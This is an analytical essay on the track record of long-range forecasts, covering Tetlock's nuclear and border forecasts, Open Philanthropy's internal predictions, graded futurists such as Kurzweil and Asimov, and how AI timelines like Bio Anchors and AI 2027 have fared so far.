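Both groups ranked the three future nuclear powers as the most likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but the specialists separated them much more clearly from Iraq. The specialists did slightly worse than the generalists on Iran, which Tetlock and colleagues regard as a near miss. The specialists' overall advantage would have grown a little if Iran had become a nuclear power, and would have shrunk but not disappeared if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed it.

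The scores for the nuclear war forecasts depend more on a single event. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the generalists gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the generalists would have scored better, with an average Brier score of .73 against the specialists' .85. We can't tell from one outcome which group was closer to the true risk.

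The probability scale caused another problem. It went up in steps of ten percentage points, and forecasters were told to answer zero if the true figure seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. A forecaster who saw a 4% risk gave the same answer as one who saw a one-in-a-million risk. This makes little difference to a Brier score, but it means the study can't show whether experts distinguish between small risks, which matters most for catastrophes.

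The 25-year forecasts were also imperfectly calibrated. On average, they were 6 percentage points too high for nuclear weapons and 3 too low for borders, so correcting the forecasts on one subject for the bias found in the other would have increased their error.

The study also leaves out some of the original project's 25-year questions, including those on carbon dioxide emissions and mass starvation. Its results therefore apply to two subjects that the researchers chose as suitable for testing.

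### Why expertise helped with weapons but not borders

Political scientists who commented on the study tried to explain the difference. According to Tetlock and colleagues, *What is predictable?* (Treisman, 2024) argues that events are easier to forecast when their causes are regular. Expertise helps most when the causes are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

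Treisman also argues that a long-range forecast can be easier than a short-range one. In his own research, higher income is consistently linked to democratisation over 10 to 20 years, but not necessarily over shorter periods. He thinks that economic development makes democracy more likely, but that the change usually comes only after a disruption such as an economic crisis, a military defeat or a new leader. A twenty-year window is more likely than a two-year window to include such a disruption, so a forecaster doesn't need to know exactly when it will happen.

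Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that outsiders underestimate how hard it is to build a bomb because nuclear proliferation is so technical. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit Japan and South Korea, which had the technical means. Generalists gave them a 10% chance of going nuclear, and specialists gave them 5%. Etel Solingen, another commentator, has an explanation that fits these cases better. She suspects that generalists expected any capable state with dangerous neighbours to want a bomb, and gave too little weight to domestic politics and international pressure.

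Poast's larger complaint is that yes-or-no forecasts are the wrong thing to score, because a good theory predicts what will happen under certain conditions. His example is the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war. The prediction depended on NATO dissolving, but NATO expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was "actually quite accurate," though it would be fairer to call it untested, since its condition was never met. Conditional forecasts may be more useful to a policymaker, but they are harder to score because many of the conditions will never be met.

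### Open Philanthropy's own forecasts

Open Philanthropy has published one review of its staff's forecasts. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. The average Brier score was .217, against .25 for answering 50% every time.

Most of that modest advantage came from calibration. For example, events that staff rated at 60–70% happened 66% of the time, though only five of the eight rated above 90% did. Discrimination was weak, with a score of .037 out of a possible .25. Muehlhauser's explanation is that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on how much they know, but need to research each question to discriminate well. Grant investigators made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

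The review has almost no bearing on long-range forecasting. About half of the predictions had horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more. Staff began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's web page *Internal Forecasts*, so none of the ten-year forecasts in that record could have come due by the time of the review.

Within this narrow range, Prieto found no clear relationship between horizon and accuracy. He suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. Results from other forecasting platforms offer some support for this. As the horizon grew, accuracy fell in the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers chose the questions, but tended to improve on PredictionBook, a website where users choose their own. Grant investigators also chose their own questions and usually scored the answers themselves.

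No later accuracy review appears to exist, although the organisation invested more in forecasting for a time. In *New Grantmaking Program*, Tereick (2024) announced that forecasting had become an official focus area and that he would lead both the grantmaking and the internal forecasting work. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving said in an update to its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools that it was closing its Forecasting Fund. The fund became inactive on 30 March, but the organisation still makes some forecasting grants through other programmes, and its grantmakers still attach probabilities to the outcomes they expect. Any ten-year forecasts they made in 2016 are only now reaching their end dates.

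## What the report means for AI timelines and scenarios

In the Open Philanthropy report, Muehlhauser makes no claim about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated capability, often given as a probability for each year. He found that the record of past long-range forecasts is too poor to show whether such forecasts succeed, which is no reason to trust or dismiss a forecast of advanced AI by 2050. Two writers who wanted a firmer answer looked at other old predictions, and in 2022 they reached nearly opposite conclusions about AI.

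### Are futurists' records good enough?

Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people are bad at predicting the distant future, so nobody should act on such claims. Karnofsky looked for systematic evidence on this, cited Muehlhauser on how hard it is to find, and commissioned the Arb study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. He chose these writers because they were famous for their fiction. Choosing people famous for good predictions would have guaranteed a good record.

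Arb searched 475 files covering about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

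Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that people in 2014 would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. This test is easier than the one Mullins set, because an undated prediction can't be wrong about timing.

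Karnofsky thinks AI forecasts deserve at least as much trust as the novelists' forecasts. The novelists were mostly guessing, while people forecasting AI had surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports, practised calibration and stated probabilities. He argues that even if all that work added nothing, a forecast that might be as good as Asimov's or as bad as Heinlein's would still be worth taking seriously.

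That last step is the strongest, because an enormous change can be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. But the hit rates don't show how likely such a change is, because they average over bold and cautious predictions. It is also unclear how much the extra effort helps, since the careful institutions in Mullins's study got only 36% right, though under a stricter rule about timing.

A software engineer who graded futurists in the same year was much less impressed. To avoid picking winners or losers himself, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and he read their predictions strictly as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others made predictions that were too vague or too far ahead to score. The people he rated highly, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their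 own fields in depth. But he picked them from memory, and the one technologist he scored among them, who got about 50%, mostly looked only five to ten years ahead. The comparison therefore can't show whether they did better because of expertise, shorter horizons or the way he chose them.

The critic saw the futurists' habits in AI forecasting too, especially their confidence that exponential trends would continue. His main example was Bio Anchors, an Open Philanthropy model that estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, and when someone could afford it. According to Karnofsky's summary, the model puts the chance of such an AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The critic objected that the figure for 2100 could range from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes, and that the person who estimated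 the fall in price was not a chip specialist.

A defender of the model replied that moving the figure from 34% to 78% takes a ten-million-fold change in the price of computing. The model spreads its uncertainty over about twenty factors of ten, so each factor of ten adds only five or six percentage points. This answers the objection that one arbitrary number largely determines the result, but no track record exists to show whether spreading the probability so evenly is a good way to forecast.

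### One forecaster, many grades

Kurzweil shows how much a verdict depends on the list of predictions and the grading rule.

| Predictions | Who graded them, and how | Share counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| 147 since the 1990s | a business partner; a year or two late still counts | 86% |
| 1999 book, about 2009 | volunteers; true or weakly true | about half |
| 1999 book, about 2019 | volunteers; true or weakly true | about a quarter |
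| 105 of those about 2019 | most common grade is "true" | 13% |
| the same 105 | average grade is nearer "true" than "weakly true" | 3% |
| 59 from a Wikipedia list | the critic, as written | 7% |

Karnofsky relied on the two volunteer assessments and called the record something between "mediocre" and "fine". The critic objected that the volunteers' pooled grades were meaningless because many volunteers had skipped questions. In reply, another writer recounted without the nine volunteers who had skipped the most. Under each averaging method, the number of true predictions stayed the same as before, so the skipped questions mattered little. The choice of method mattered more, since it changed the number of true predictions from 3 out of 105 to 14.

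Vague wording explains some of the spread in the grades. Kurzweil predicted that cochlear implants would be very effective and widely used by 2019. "True" was the most common grade, but many volunteers graded the prediction false or nearly false, presumably because they interpreted "widely" differently.

The critic also refused to grade statements that something "may" happen, because no outcome could prove them wrong. That is reasonable when calculating a hit rate, but it left only the confident statements, and he then criticised futurists for being too certain.

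The right standard depends on the forecast's purpose. If a technology forecast for 2009 arrives in 2016, the forecast was useless to someone planning for 2009 but useful to someone asking whether the technology would arrive at all. An AI timeline is a claim about dates, so the stricter standard suits it better.

### The seven obstacles and an AI timeline

The AI Futures Project, a research group, publishes one of the most closely watched AI timelines. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a company building general AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thinks there is a 50% chance of reaching the milestone, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

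This forecast looks only about two years ahead, so it isn't long-range by Muehlhauser's threshold. His finding applies more directly to models like Bio Anchors, which gives an even chance of transformative AI by 2055. But the obstacles he describes can affect forecasts at any horizon, and this timeline overcomes some of them. For example, it includes probabilities, so a judge won't have to guess how confident Kokotajlo was.

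The definition is hard to apply because companies can keep both their engineers and their AI, so a judge would have to guess which they would give up if they had to choose. Naming a judge in advance, as Muehlhauser suggests, would help. A 2022 forecasting tournament did this when it asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.

AI companies also hold much of the relevant data. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

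The forecast relies heavily on the trend in METR's "time horizon", the length of the longest coding tasks, timed by how long they take skilled people, that a model completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how quickly this horizon doubles from 5.5 months to 4, so ten doublings would take 40 months instead of 55. He also cut the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, this lower requirement shortens the forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or six months. A good test would compare his forecast with a baseline that extends the old trend and keeps the three-year requirement.

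The forecasters have better incentives than those in most of the old exercises because they use their own names and grade some of their predictions in public. But they revise their timelines every few months, so a fair judge has to score every version, not just the latest. If mid-2028 turns out to be right, it will be hard to tell whether that was because of the trend, the model or Kokotajlo's impression of Opus. It will also be little evidence of whether he can forecast anything other than coding.

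### Is a scenario a forecast?

An AI scenario is a connected story of how AI development could unfold. The scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) begins in 2025. In late 2027, before superintelligence arrives, it splits into two endings, a race and a slowdown. For Mullins's study, Muehlhauser wanted forecasts of what was likely, not sketches of possible futures. *AI 2027* has features of both. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess and give their goal as "predictive accuracy", but they also describe it as "one of many possible futures".

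AI 2027 would meet Muehlhauser's test of intention, though not his ten-year minimum. It is easy to misread, because its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when they published it, but their medians were later. A forecaster might, for example, give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance by the end of 2027 is only 30%, and the median falls in 2029. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2027, that would not refute the forecast.

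Each step added to a scenario lowers the chance that all of it happens. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten steps it is 11%. The final outcome may be more likely than that, because it could also come about in other ways. If there is a 25% chance of reaching it when the five-step sequence fails, the total is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.25, or about 50%. Few readers should expect every event in *AI 2027* to happen as described, and the first one that doesn't would be little evidence about whether its main claim is right.

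The same detail makes it easier to check than most scenarios. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared its figures for 2025 with what happened, and their review shows where the obstacles remain:

- The leading company in the story is fictional, so the graders had to decide which real company to compare it with.
- Companies keep their computing power secret. The graders could not rule out a training run larger than that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.
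- The story presents its events as things that happen, without a probability for each.
- Some predictions were too easy. The graders note that AI companies already had written specifications for their models' behaviour when the scenario came out.

The review can't show which method worked either, because the scenario was based on a combination of trends, war games, expert advice and personal experience. Two of the people who wrote the scenario also graded it, but they published the spreadsheet so others can check the grading.

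### AI forecasts that have partly come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first results of a 2022 study of 169 experts and superforecasters. The table shows the study's best-known AI question alongside forecasts from two scenarios, *AI 2027* and Kokotajlo's 2021 *What 2026 Looks Like*.

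| Forecast | Horizon | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | about 3 years | 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) for AI gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI reached it in July 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | a few months | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | under a year | leading company's revenue at an annual rate of $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
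| *AI 2027* | a few months | a $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | about 3 years | largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | about right |

None of these horizons comes near ten years.

In the tournament, AI systems also did better than most forecasters expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across these three tests and the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But the participants' median forecasts for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 were 32 and 60 times too high, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions that had come due, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than forecasts that assumed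 no change or simply extended the trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found a similar pattern over the following period. Superforecasters and the public underestimated 18 months of AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Underestimating progress is the opposite of the error that the critic of futurists warned about. But these forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be, because they were all about the same burst of progress and could all be wrong for the same reason.

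*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%. These figures depend on how the predictions are averaged. The 65% gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Averaging the fifteen individual predictions gives 75% on the original data, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the path on the graph they originally shared, which contained an error.

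By November 2026, the same group thought one part of AI development was ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues combined METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed with its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. However, the five-month lead depends on using the middle of METR's range. Applying the same 80% to the full range means AI's contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4 times.

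In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI research has sped up but thinks Lifland and colleagues go too far in giving a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every intellectual task before 2028. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research. People with longer timelines often expect progress in other fields to depend on data that companies will be slow to collect, and METR's estimate gives them no reason to change their minds. None of the grades of the scenario so far has tested its step from faster AI research to faster progress in other fields.

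The older scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, gives another reason to treat the steps separately. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that its technical forecasts held up, including the forecast that chatbots would write notes to themselves as they reason, while its political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. That fits Wise's finding about much older predictions. The later parts of an AI scenario usually depend on governments and the public as well as on technology.

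### The bias in early scores

If someone grades a timeline early by checking only the milestones that AI has already reached against the dates forecasters expected, the forecasts will look too slow even when they are not.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones an even chance of arriving within ten years, with the same chance each year until it arrives. After three years, about 19 will have arrived (1 − 0.5^0.3 ≈ 0.19), all at least seven years before their median dates. A list of milestones that have arrived would omit the other 81, many of which will arrive late. The list would also hide the error of someone who expected all 100 within two years, because it would omit the 81 that were overdue.

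The solution is to fix the list of milestones and the scoring date in advance, then count every milestone on the list. The forecaster in the example gave each milestone a 19% chance of arriving within three years, and 19% of them did.

This bias could affect the Olympiad question because it asked for the year in which AI would win gold, and the Forecasting Research Institute could settle it in 2025 only because AI had already succeeded. The three test questions asked for the best score by a set date, so they could have been settled on that date whether or not AI did well. Without the Olympiad question, the average probability that forecasters gave the actual outcomes rises to 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, so early scoring explains little of their underestimate.

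The grading of *AI 2027* avoids the problem differently, by including 2025 targets that AI missed. An independent project, *ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, also has a category for "Not Yet Testable" predictions, so readers can see how much of the scenario is still unresolved.

Good early scores may not identify the best long-range forecasters either. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100, so we can't yet use it to choose between those estimates. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, including the one about Bostrom, on which superforecasters forecast a 1% chance and experts 9%. Those forecasts will then be eight years old, two years short of what Muehlhauser calls long-range.
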